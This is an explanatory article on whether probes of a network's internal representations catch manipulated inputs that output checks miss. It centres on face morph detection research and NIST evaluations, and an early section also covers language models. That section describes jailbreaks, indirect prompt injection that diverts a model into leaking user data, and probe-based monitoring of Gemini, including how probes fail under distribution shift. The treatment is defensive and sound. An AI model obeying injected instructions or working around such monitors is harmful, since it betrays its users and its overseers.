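# Can inspecting a model's internal representations catch manipulated inputs that its outputs miss?

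## What is the difference between checking outputs and checking internal representations?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists between the input and the output are the network's internal representations. People who use the system normally see only the output, such as whether a border gate opens or whether a chatbot answers.

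Some people design inputs to make a model produce a wrong result. A traveller can apply for a passport with a photo that blends two faces, so that two people can travel on it. Someone planning a cyberattack can word a request so that a chatbot gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. An output-level check tries to catch these inputs using only what the model emits, such as a match score, a label, a confidence level or a reply. Another approach is to look for traces of the manipulation in the model's internal representations. Biometrics researchers have worked on detecting fake faces for well over a decade. Language-model developers came to the problem later, but Google DeepMind already runs detectors that read the internals of Gemini, its main language model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

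### From photo to gate, from prompt to reply

*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Marcel, 2025) depicts a face recognition system as a sequence of sensor, feature extractor, comparator and decision, with a database of reference faces. At an automatic border gate, the sensor is a camera. Software finds the face in the picture, aligns it and crops it. The feature extractor, a neural network, then turns the picture into an embedding, a vector that summarises the face. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) examines two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, which produce embeddings of 128 and 512 numbers respectively. The gate gets a second embedding from the passport photo in the same way. The comparator calculates a match score, which measures how similar the two vectors are, for instance from the angle between them, and compares it with a fixed threshold. *Robustness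 Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) describes this step for ArcFace.

Each step reduces the amount of data. A colour picture of 250 by 250 pixels holds 187,500 numbers, the ArcFace embedding holds 512, the match score is one number, and the gate's decision is a yes or no.

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state or activation. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers before the first word of the reply.

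A detector can sit at any point on either path:

| Where the detector sits | Face matcher | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| At the input | A separate network examines the photo | A text classifier reads the prompt |
| Inside | A probe reads the embedding or an earlier layer | A probe reads the hidden states |
| At the output | A rule tests the match score | A text classifier reads the reply, or a rule tests whether the model refused |

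A text classifier is a separate model that predicts whether a prompt or a reply is harmful. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal representations.

### Five kinds of attack

A spoof, or presentation attack, is a fake shown to the sensor, such as a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. The attacker wants to pass as an enrolled person, or sometimes just to avoid recognition, and doesn't need to know how the system works. Marcel's examples range from primary school children in China, who opened face-recognition lockers with a photo of the owner, to custom silicone masks that cost about $4,000 each. Anything that is not an attack is called bona fide. When the matcher accepts a printed photo of Alice as Alice, it has arguably made no mistake, because the photo does show Alice. Its score measures likeness, not whether a live person is in front of the camera.

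A morph is a face image that blends two people so that it matches both. The attacker submits it with a passport application, and the result is a genuine passport that both people can use. Ngan and Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (2025) that a passport gate lets both people through because the morph is similar enough to each person's live photo.

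An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has made a small, deliberate change so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of such attacks, cites the well-known case of stop signs that a vision model classifies as speed limit signs. The attacker's aim is usually the wrong label itself.

The last two attacks target language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon or a break-in. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for the user, in order to divert it from the user's task and make it, for example, send out the user's private data. Vassilev and colleagues call this variant indirect prompt injection,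 and attribute it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

### How a probe works

The standard probe is linear, and its formula is short:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the internal representation, such as an embedding or one token's hidden state, and the vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the constant b gives the total z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts to a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the input is an attack. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

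A researcher can find w by logistic regression, using inputs labelled 1 for attacks and 0 for genuine ones. The researcher runs each input through the model once and stores h. Training can start with all weights at zero, so that p is 0.5 for every input. It then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an attack and −log(1 − p) for a genuine input, so confident errors are penalized most. In the simplest procedure, each example shifts w by a small step in proportion to (label − p)·h. This moves w towards the h of attacks that scored too low and away from the h of genuine inputs that scored too high. After many rounds, w settles on a direction that separates the two groups in the training data as well as the method can.

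Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), compared them to thermometers because they measure a model without changing it. They also noted that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search for w can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Researchers sometimes replace the linear formula with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

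A prompt has one h per token, so a detector has to combine the values of w·h into one score. The simplest way is to average them, but an average dilutes a single harmful passage in a long document. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that instead use the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text. If the final score is above a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues its reply.

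### Whose internals?

The formula works on any vector from any network, so a developer can probe either the model under attack or another network given the same input. Both count as detection from "deep features" or "representations", which causes confusion because they test different things. A probe on the attacked model tests whether that model carries a trace of the manipulation, while a probe on another network tests whether the input carries a trace that the other network encodes. The second network starts again from the raw photo or text, so in this respect it belongs with detectors that read the input directly.

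Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues show how many intermediate steps there are in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026). They look for spoofs and morphs with general-purpose models that can process images, at five levels of access:

1. They ask the model for a score between 0 and 1.
2. They take its raw scores for 40 variants of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and train a small network on those.
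3. They retrain the language side of a model on questions about fake faces.
4. They train a linear probe on a frozen vision encoder, the component that turns an image into vectors.
5. They retrain the encoder along with the probe.

Levels 1 and 2 check only outputs, although 40 raw scores provide more information than one answer. Level 4 is a probe in the strict sense. Level 5 involves retraining, which changes the numbers the encoder computes, so a good result no longer shows that the original encoder held the signal in readable form. A probe on an image model's encoder can show that the model contains evidence missing from its answers, but this reveals nothing directly about the face matcher at the gate, which is a different model from any tested here.

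Most biometric detectors use features from a network other than the matcher, largely because of how the matcher is trained. *ArcFace* (2018) describes a method that pulls embeddings of the same person close together and pushes those of different people apart. Under this training, Alice's live face and a printed photo of her count as the same person. A perfect matcher would give both the same embedding, so a probe could not tell them apart. Real matchers are imperfect, but there is little reason to start from a network that learned to ignore differences in how an image was produced. Marcel accordingly shows the matcher and the spoof detector as separate components whose scores a system can combine. The detector may even have its own sensor, such as a thermal or infrared camera, whose data the matcher never receives.

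The exception is differential morph detection, which compares the suspect passport photo with a trusted live one. Ngan and Grother note that developers usually build these detectors on face recognition. The evidence of morphing is a difference in identity between the two photos, which a face matcher's embedding should preserve.

With language models, by contrast, checking internal representations has the advantage, largely because of cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring all traffic with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. A probe adds only a few multiplications, because the first model has already computed its hidden states. A language model also has to predict all sorts of text, harmful and harmless, so there is no obvious reason for its hidden states to lose the information that distinguishes them. A developer needs access to those hidden states to use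 a probe. Google has that access for Gemini, but a company that rents a model over the internet normally gets only the replies.

### Counting the errors

A detector's miss rate is the share of attacks that it accepts as genuine, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags as attacks. The official names for these rates depend on the attack. For spoofs, the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 uses APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) for the miss rate and BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) for the false alarm rate. For morphs, ISO/IEC 20059 uses MACER (morphing attack classification error rate) and BSCER (bona fide sample classification error rate). Usage is still mixed. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing public test of morph detectors, switched from BPCER to BSCER in June 2025, while *FD-MAD* (2026) reports its morph results as APCER and BPCER.

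Suppose a detector gives five attacks the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35, and five genuine inputs the scores 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. It flags everything above a threshold. The errors depend on where that threshold is:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 0% | 20% |

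The equal error rate, here 20%, is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. The last column shows the average of these two rates at each threshold, called the average classification error rate (ACER). A detector that flags everything, flags nothing, or guesses at random has an ACER of 50%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine input. It doesn't require a threshold. In the example, the attack scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of an attack and a genuine input, so the AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

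These measures can give very different results for the same detector. If a new camera halved every score in the example, the ranking would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.88. The equal error rate would still be 20%, because a threshold of 0.25 would now work as 0.50 did before. But if the operator left the threshold at 0.50, the detector would flag nothing and its ACER would be 50%. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues guard against flattering figures by setting the threshold on one batch of data and measuring ACER on another. AUROC and equal error rates don't account for this problem, so they are a little optimistic for anyone who has to fix a threshold in advance.

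Security evaluations often fix one error rate and report the other. *FATE MORPH* lists miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. For one of its measures, *Face Re-morphing* (2026) instead reports the false alarm rate at a miss rate of 1%. These two kinds of figures cannot be compared directly.

### The compression argument

The main theoretical reason to inspect a network's internal state is that the network compresses that state to produce its output. Any evidence of manipulation in the output must therefore come from the state, which may also contain evidence that the output omits.

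Alain and Bengio give the formal version, the data processing inequality. Write M for the fact of whether an input is manipulated, and I(M; Z) for the mutual information between M and some quantity Z, meaning how much Z reduces the uncertainty about M. The input x determines the internal state h, and h determines the output y, apart from any random choices. It follows that

I(M; y) ≤ I(M; h) ≤ I(M; x)

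Internal representations that contain more information than the output are easy to find. Terhörst and colleagues could predict 74 of 113 attributes from face embeddings, including glasses and hairstyles, none of which are part of a match score. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, although later layers of a model can still produce a wrong answer.

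The argument is weaker for language models than for face matchers. A match score is a single number, so it omits nearly all the information in the embedding. A language model's reply can run to hundreds of words, and a successful jailbreak produces a harmful reply, which a text classifier can check. The reply to a prompt injection may also be visibly off-topic. How much evidence of manipulation is missing from the output depends on the system and the attack.

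A more serious difficulty is that, by the same inequality, the raw input holds at least as much information about the manipulation as any internal layer does. Any advantage of checking an internal layer must therefore come from the information being easier to read there. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person see that they need to run.

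Xu, Zhao and colleagues formally defined this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and measure how much better the best member of V predicts M when it sees Z than when it sees nothing. An intercepted encrypted message has full mutual information with the enemy's plans, but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting the message increases the usable information but cannot increase the mutual information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A learned representation cannot hold more information than its input, but a given predictor may be able to use more of it.

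This argument supports using probes, but it doesn't guarantee that the internal state will be easier to read than the output, because usable information can rise or fall from one layer to the next. Researchers have to test this for each attack.

Even if a probe can read a trace of manipulation, it may not catch new attacks. Training picks whichever w separates the training examples. If all the spoofs in the training set came from one printer, the probe may learn that printer's dot pattern. *Representation in large language models* (2025) credits Levinstein and Herrmann with the general point that a probe may track a feature that was only correlated with the target in its training data. Kramár and colleagues name fragility under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data, as the key problem with their own probes.

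A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The trace may be missing, it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect, or the training set may have been too small, as Terhörst and colleagues point out for face attributes.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, repeats this caution throughout. It matters less for a detector than for a theory of how the model works, because a detector can catch manipulated inputs using information the model ignores. But if an attack works without the trace the probe has learned to detect, an attacker who finds out about the probe can try to remove the trace and keep the attack working.

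## Do a face matcher's embeddings reveal a morph that its match score accepts?

A face matcher at a border has to accept travellers whose passport photos are years old, and who have since grown a beard or are standing in bad light. Operators therefore set the threshold for the match score only high enough to stop most people who try to travel on someone else's passport. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends a false match rate of 0.1%, at which the matcher accepts one in every thousand comparisons between different people. A morph can still pass at this threshold because half of it comes from the traveller's own face.

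*Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (Kessler, Raja and colleagues, 2024) measured this threshold for several open-source matchers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ArcFace accepted pairs of photos above about 0.50, and MagFace, a more accurate matcher, above about 0.33.

The embeddings of two unrelated people are usually close to a right angle. A morph whose embedding lies halfway between them is therefore about 45 degrees from each, which gives it a cosine score of about 0.71. That is well above both matchers' thresholds, whichever person is at the gate. Unequal blends work less well. If the attacker supplies a quarter of the face and an accomplice the rest, the same arithmetic gives the attacker a score of 0.25/√(0.25² + 0.75²), or about 0.32, just below both thresholds.

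### The same score in different directions

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. Person A is at the gate, and a trusted live photo gives the embedding (1, 0, 0). An unrelated person B has the embedding (0, 1, 0). A might present either of these passport photos:

| Passport photo | Embedding | Score against A | Score against B | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph of A and B | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (−0.29, 0.71, 0) |
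| Genuine but badly lit photo of A | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | (−0.29, 0, 0.71) |

The morph and the bad photo both score 0.71 against A, so no threshold on that score can accept one and reject the other. The last column, which subtracts A's embedding from each photo's, separates them because the morph differs from A in the direction of another person and the bad photo in the direction of bad lighting. A linear probe with weights (0, 1, −1) would give the morph 0.71 and the bad photo −0.71.

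For vectors of length 1, the squared length of their difference is always 2 − 2 × score. The match score therefore determines the length of the difference vector, here 0.77 in both cases, but not its direction. A classifier given the whole difference vector can use both its length and its direction.

The toy example leaves out a lot. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none of them is reserved for lighting. Flaws in the live photo also affect the difference. Morphing software blends pixels, so the morph's embedding lies only roughly between those of the two people. A good matcher has learned to ignore most changes in lighting, so a genuine photo's embedding would rarely shift as far as it does in the example.

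The biggest omission is that B could be anyone. If B's embedding were (0, −1, 0), the same probe would give the morph −0.71 and fail to flag it. A useful detector has to learn the directions that distinguish people in general, not just the direction of one accomplice, and respond to large deviations either way, which a single linear formula is badly suited to do.

### The experiment that established the method

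*Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that researchers still use as a baseline. It runs the passport photo and the live photo through the same face recognition network, subtracts one embedding from the other and passes the difference to a support vector machine. The support vector machine is trained on genuine pairs, which are two ordinary photos of one person, and attack pairs, which are a morph and a live photo of someone whose face was used to make it.

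The support vector machine uses a radial basis function kernel, so it scores a new difference vector by its closeness to stored training examples. Nearby morph examples raise the score and nearby genuine ones lower it, so the boundary between the two can curve. This classifier did better than the three other kinds that Scherhag and colleagues tried.

They left the recognition network frozen, partly because they had too few photos to retrain it safely. They also argued that a network that had not been trained on morphs could not have learned the quirks of any particular morphing program.

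The photos came from two public databases, FERET (529 usable people) and FRGCv2 (533). Good portraits served as passport photos, and less controlled pictures stood in for live ones. The less controlled pictures were converted to greyscale because some border gates capture greyscale. The FERET pictures vary in pose and expression, while the FRGCv2 pictures also vary in lighting, focus and background.

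Scherhag and colleagues made morphs with four programs, all of which locate landmarks on the two faces, warp the faces to a common shape and average them. FaceMorpher and a home-made tool based on OpenCV left visible ghosting around the hair and neck. FaceFusion and the University of Bologna's UBO-Morpher hid such traces by pasting in parts of an original photo.

They first checked that the morphs worked as attacks. These are the shares that ArcFace and an unnamed commercial matcher accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%, when each person supplied half the face:

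| Morphing program | ArcFace, FERET | ArcFace, FRGCv2 | Commercial, FERET | Commercial, FRGCv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceFusion | 93.0% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 79.4% |
| FaceMorpher | 75.7% | 50.0% | 88.6% | 60.1% |
| OpenCV | 79.9% | 54.0% | 91.3% | 62.8% |
| UBO-Morpher | 92.9% | 72.4% | 96.9% | 81.5% |

When the attacker supplied only 25% of the face, the matchers accepted between 2% and 33% of the morphs. Neither matcher rejected any genuine traveller at these thresholds, so the thresholds were not unusually lax or strict for ordinary use.

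For the detection test, Scherhag and colleagues trained on one database and tested on the other, using morphs from one program at a time. Each range below gives the equal error rates over all 16 combinations of training and test program:

| What the detector used | Trained on FERET, tested on FRGCv2 | Trained on FRGCv2, tested on FERET |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace embeddings | 3.2–7.1% | 0.6–3.2% |
| Eyedea embeddings (commercial) | 10.3–17.2% | 2.9–8.3% |
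| FaceNet embeddings | 19.8–26.8% | 8.2–14.4% |
| Skin and image texture | 38.6–51.3% | 12.9–37.7% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 41.2–45.5% | 35.6–43.0% |
| Demorphing (no training) | 3.4–8.6% | 4.1–7.7% |

Only the ArcFace row strictly tests whether the attacked matcher's own embeddings reveal the morph, because Eyedea and FaceNet were not among the matchers under attack. ArcFace's embeddings clearly reveal morphs that its match score accepts. The match score accepted 77% of the FaceFusion morphs made from FRGCv2, while the detector's equal error rate on them never exceeded 7.1%. Even if ArcFace had accepted every morph the detector missed, the detector would have missed only about 9% of the accepted morphs.

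A detector set to its equal error rate of 7% misses 7% of morphs and also stops 7% of honest travellers. If the operator allowed it to miss one morph in ten, it would still stop 4.5% of honest travellers in the worst case, or about one in 22.

Texture detectors did little better than guessing on FRGCv2, whose photos have uneven light and focus. Printing and scanning a photo can also remove the fine traces that morphing leaves, but it barely affected the ArcFace detector. In one comparison, a detector trained on unprocessed FaceMorpher images had an equal error rate of 7.3% on unprocessed FaceFusion morphs and 7.2% on printed, scanned and compressed ones. This suggests that the detector responds to a second identity rather than to damaged pixels.

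The detector's mistakes fit that idea too. On FRGCv2, it flagged some genuine travellers who had strong facial expressions or headgear in the live photo. On FERET, it mostly missed morphs that closely resembled the live photo. Because the detector assigned high confidence to these wrong answers, Scherhag and colleagues thought moving its threshold would hardly help.

The morphs were also easier to detect than those of a determined attacker, who would seek out a lookalike. Scherhag and colleagues went down a list and paired each person with the next suitable person of the same sex, without looking for a close resemblance.

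### Better matchers help both sides

The detector did far better with embeddings from ArcFace than with those from the older FaceNet, which suggests that a better recogniser gives more useful embeddings. The commercial Eyedea network came second, so commercial networks don't always give the most useful embeddings.

Kessler and colleagues compared two face matchers, MagFace and ArcFace, more directly. At a false match rate of 0.1%, MagFace wrongly rejected 0.4% of genuine pairs in their data and ArcFace rejected 5.1%. They then trained the same kind of support vector machine to detect morphs from each matcher's difference vectors. When the detectors were set to miss 10% of morphs, the one using MagFace raised about half as many false alarms as the one using ArcFace.

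Some of this gain may come from differences in photo quality rather than identity. MagFace's training gives higher-quality photos longer embeddings, and Kessler and colleagues suggest that the detector benefits when morphs and genuine photos differ in quality. One of the four morphing programs they used produced rather blurry pictures, and morphs from all four programs appeared in both the training and test data. In NIST's independent test, the MagFace detector did better than the ArcFace detector on some sets of morphs and worse on others.

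More accurate matchers are also easier to fool, which Kessler and colleagues call the "morphing attack paradox". Their figures imply that MagFace accepted about 72% of UBO morphs of randomly paired people, while ArcFace accepted about 27%. For morphs of lookalikes chosen by a third matcher, the shares rose to about 95% and 60%. DeepFace, a much weaker matcher, accepted only about 1% of the random morphs, but it also rejected 78% of genuine pairs, too many for use at a border gate.

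An accurate matcher can still accept morphs, because recognising people despite age, pose and lighting requires it to tolerate some distance between two photos of the same person, and a morph can fall within that distance. A matcher that separates strangers well can also use a lower similarity threshold at the same false match rate. MagFace's threshold allows an angle of about 70 degrees between two embeddings, and ArcFace's about 60. In the toy geometry, a morph with 30% of the attacker's face would score 0.39 against the attacker, which is above MagFace's threshold but below ArcFace's.

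Commercial products show a similar pattern. NIST plots each matcher's failure rate on ordinary photos against its vulnerability to morphs, at a false match rate of 0.01%, ten times stricter than in these experiments. It counts a morph as successful only if both contributors match it. In May 2026 NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that over seven years their matchers had become much better at recognising genuine people, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. Ngan hoped that the morphing problem might go away if developers worked on telling twins apart.

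That would mean training matchers to separate very similar faces, which should also push a morph further from each contributor. Until then, better recognition makes an additional morph detector more necessary, but also gives it more useful embeddings.

### How much can the match score do by itself?

Scherhag and colleagues' comparison omits an obvious alternative, a second, stricter threshold on the match score. The acceptance rates of 50% to 97% come from a threshold designed to keep out strangers. An operator could keep that threshold for recognition and use the stricter one to flag morphs, without inspecting the embedding.

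Kessler and colleagues thought a stricter threshold could work for MagFace, whose scores for morphs and genuine photos overlapped only slightly. The overlap was larger for ArcFace and two commercial matchers, so using one with those matchers would stop many more honest travellers.

*Face Re-morphing* tests this idea using the average of four recent recognition networks. It treats the two people blended in a morph separately because the accomplice presents the photo when applying for the passport and the criminal later presents it at the gate. FEI Morph Version 2 has 400 genuine comparisons and morphs from seven methods. On this dataset, the match score alone, with its own threshold, had an equal error rate of 1.7% for the criminal and 15% for the accomplice.

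Scherhag and colleagues' method has published results of 6.8% and 17.8% on Version 1 of the same dataset. This comparison weakens the case for the difference vector, but it doesn't prove that the plain score is better, because the versions, networks and test procedures differ. Some of their improvement may have come from setting a threshold for the right task. A fair test would run the plain score and the difference-vector classifier on the same matcher and the same photos, and neither work reports one. The difference vector's direction should matter most when live photos are poor, because a badly lit genuine photo and a morph can get the same score.

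*Face Re-morphing* tries to get more out of match scores by changing the input. It blends the suspect passport photo with the live photo, and measures how much closer the blend is to the live photo than the original was:

Δs = cos(live, blend) − cos(passport, live)

If the passport photo is genuine, the software is blending two pictures of the same person, so the match score should hardly change. If the photo is a morph, the blend contains more of the traveller than the morph did, so the score should rise.

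If blending two photos simply averaged their embeddings, Δs would be no better than the plain score. An original score of s would become √((1 + s)/2), so the change would depend only on s, and Δs would rank suspect photos exactly as the plain score does. In the toy example, the morph and the badly lit photo would both rise from 0.71 to 0.92. Any improvement must come from the ways in which real blending software and real matchers depart from simple averaging.

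In practice the improvement was modest and depended on the blending software:

| Score used, FEI Morph Version 2 | Criminal | Accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain match score | 1.7% | 15% |
| Δs, blending with OpenCV | 1.2% | 12% |
| Δs, blending with MorDIFF | 1.1% | 11% |
| Δs, blending with StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.5% | 24% |

MorDIFF and StyleGAN2-ADA are generative image models. *Face Re-morphing* suggests that StyleGAN2-ADA changed the person's identity while reconstructing the face, which would make the signal less clear.

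On Version 1, the method's equal error rate for the criminal was 1.0%, compared with 2.3% for the best earlier method. The accomplice was much harder to catch. With MorDIFF, a threshold that missed only 1% of morphs falsely flagged 1.5% of genuine photos in the criminal's case and 72% in the accomplice's. Some of these morphs contain only 30% of the criminal's face, so the photo the accomplice presents at the passport office mostly shows their own face. All the tests used digital files, without printing or scanning.

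Re-morphing is an output-level check because it needs only two match scores. An operator could use it with a commercial matcher that doesn't expose its embeddings. The same is true of demorphing, which subtracts the live face from the passport photo and uses the matcher to check whether the remainder still resembles the traveller. In Scherhag and colleagues' experiment, demorphing performed nearly as well as the ArcFace detector on FRGCv2 but did worse on FERET.

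An agency can also compare the suspect photo with photos of many people. NIST has studied this for passport renewals, where an agency can search a submitted photo against its whole database. In the toy example, the morph scores 0.71 against both A and B, while the bad photo scores 0.71 against A and 0 against B. The second score provides some of the information about direction that is missing from the first. This works only if the other contributor is in the database.

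### Other networks as detectors

An operator might not need the matcher's embeddings if a general-purpose model can compare two faces. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) showed pairs of photos to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and asked whether the passport photo was a morph. With a handwritten prompt, GPT-4o missed 70% of 120 morphs. They then had it generate 50 prompts and chose the one that worked best on photos of ten other people. With that prompt, it missed 19%. GPT-4o didn't flag any of the 40 genuine pairs with either prompt.

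Rewording the prompt removed nearly three quarters of the misses, so one wrong answer from a model is poor evidence that it can't detect a morph. The 23 morphs the model still missed were all landmark-based, the type on which Scherhag and colleagues tested their detector. The chosen prompt told the model to look for blending artefacts and inconsistent texture. Ramachandra and Li concluded that detecting harder morphs may require more use of the difference in identity between the two photos.

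*DifFoundMAD* (Gonzalez-Soler, Dörsch and colleagues, 2026) kept the differential method but replaced the face matcher's embeddings with those of general-purpose vision models, so its detector does not use the attacked matcher's internals. Its authors fine-tuned a small part of these models on morphs. The paper reports cutting the error rate at high-security settings from 6.16% to 2.17%. Training on FERET and testing on FRGC gave an equal error rate of 0.71%, and the reverse gave 1.69%.

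The older approach is still competitive. Wizwand's *Differential Morphing Attack Detection on FRGC to FERET cross-database* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists 1.60% on the second of these tests for a support vector machine using MagFace embeddings.

The gap is much larger on morphs made with diffusion models, which many image generators use. For FRGC morphs made with LADIMO, a diffusion method, Wizwand lists equal error rates of 0.1–0.2% for the MagFace detector and 22–25% for DifFoundMAD. For FRGC morphs made with StableMorph, another diffusion method, it lists DifFoundMAD's error rate as 0.6% after training on diffusion morphs but 30% after training on landmark-based ones. The MagFace detector's error rate stayed below 1% with either type of training.

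On FERET, DifFoundMAD's StableMorph results reversed. Wizwand lists its equal error rate as 10% after training on landmark-based morphs and 29% after training on diffusion morphs, so training on the more similar kind of morph didn't reliably help. DifFoundMAD did better than the MagFace detector on FERET morphs made with a third diffusion method, Greedy-DiM. It made almost no errors, while Wizwand lists the MagFace detector's rate as about 1.7%. Across these four sets of morphs, the MagFace detector's equal error rate stayed below 2%, while DifFoundMAD's ranged from zero to 30%.

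## How well does morph detection hold up with unfamiliar software or only one photo?

Differential detection needs a trusted live photo to compare against, but a passport office that takes first applications by post has only the applicant's picture. A face matcher's embedding doesn't help much here, because a morph's embedding looks like another ordinary person's. A single-photo detector therefore relies mostly on traces that the morphing software left in the image.

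### What blending leaves behind

When landmark-based software averages two faces that don't line up exactly, an edge from one lands next to the matching edge from the other. Ngan and Grother list the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows as places to check for signs of morphing, along with areas of inconsistent skin texture or colour.

Software can measure this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a row of six pixels crosses the edge of an iris, from dark (10) to light (50):

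| | Brightness of the six pixels | Second difference at the four inner pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo | 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 40, −40, 0 |
| Morph, with the other face's edge one pixel further along | 10, 10, 10, 30, 50, 50 | 0, 20, 0, −20 |

The second difference adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself, so it is zero wherever brightness is constant or changes steadily. Both edges run from 10 to 50, but the squared second differences add up to 3,200 for the genuine photo and 800 for the morph. A genuine photo that is slightly out of focus would also get a low total, so a detector has to learn which patterns of soft and doubled edges suggest a morph. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) uses the two-dimensional version, called the Laplacian, and summarises it for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels.

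Other morphing software leaves different traces. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models turn each face into a list of numbers, mix the two lists and generate a new picture from the mixture, instead of averaging pixels. The picture has flaws specific to its generator rather than doubled edges. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues cite comparisons in which GAN morphs were at least as dangerous to face matchers as landmark-based morphs and had flaws that were harder to detect.

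An attacker can also retouch a morph by hand, or print it and scan it back in. Ngan and Grother warn that either can remove the visible traces, sometimes completely. Compression can remove them too, because a small JPEG file saves space largely by discarding fine detail, where most of the traces are.

Printing and scanning also change genuine photos. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports that most single-photo detectors NIST tested flagged most of the scanned photos, whether or not they were morphs. But one detector, from the University of Bologna, missed more morphs after scanning. It caught nearly all of a set of digital morphs, and its miss rate rose by 49% (presumably percentage points) when NIST printed and scanned the same images. At a fixed threshold, higher-resolution photos led to fewer false alarms but more missed morphs.

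BioLab, a laboratory at the University of Bologna, runs public tests on printed and scanned photos. Its page *Result of algorithm NTNU 1.0 on SMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* lists an equal error rate of 54% for a single-photo detector, slightly worse than guessing. *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* lists a rate of 4.8% for a differential detector on the corresponding two-photo test, although the detector failed to process about 2% of the pairs. These results cover only one detector of each kind, so they illustrate the gap but are too few to measure it.

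### NIST's independent tests

NIST tests detectors on photos that their developers have never seen, including some morphs made with software that NIST keeps secret. Its results are therefore a better guide to how detectors handle unfamiliar attacks than most academic tests, in which the same laboratory often chooses both the training and the test morphs.

In 2020, Ngan and colleagues found that single-photo detectors set to a 1% false alarm rate generally missed more than 88% of morphs. The exception was the University of Bologna's detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques. Differential detectors also missed most morphs at this setting. With a 10% false alarm rate, however, an ArcFace-based differential detector from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, missed at most 16% on each of six datasets, a result no single-photo detector came close to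 matching.

By August 2025, NIST reported much better results. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best single-photo detectors caught up to 100% of morphs if their developers had trained them on examples from the same software. They could catch well below 40% of morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across all the morphing software tested.

Single-photo detection can thus beat differential detection on morphs made with software that developers trained the detector on. But attackers choose the software, and a differential detector that catches 72% of morphs from any program is more useful against someone who can download a new one.

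These results seem to have changed little since. NIST's January 2026 edition added one new detector, from the German company secunet. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update, Ngan said that a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate, and that new kinds of morph were still hard to detect from a single photo. NIST had recently added morphs from two diffusion methods to its test.

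A 28% miss rate is much higher than the equal error rates of a few percent that Scherhag and colleagues reported for difference vectors. Part of the reason is the threshold, since a 1% false alarm rate is stricter than most of those equal error rates. NIST's photos may also be harder, because its 2020 differential test included webcam pictures with poor poses and lighting.

### Training on one kind of morph and testing on another

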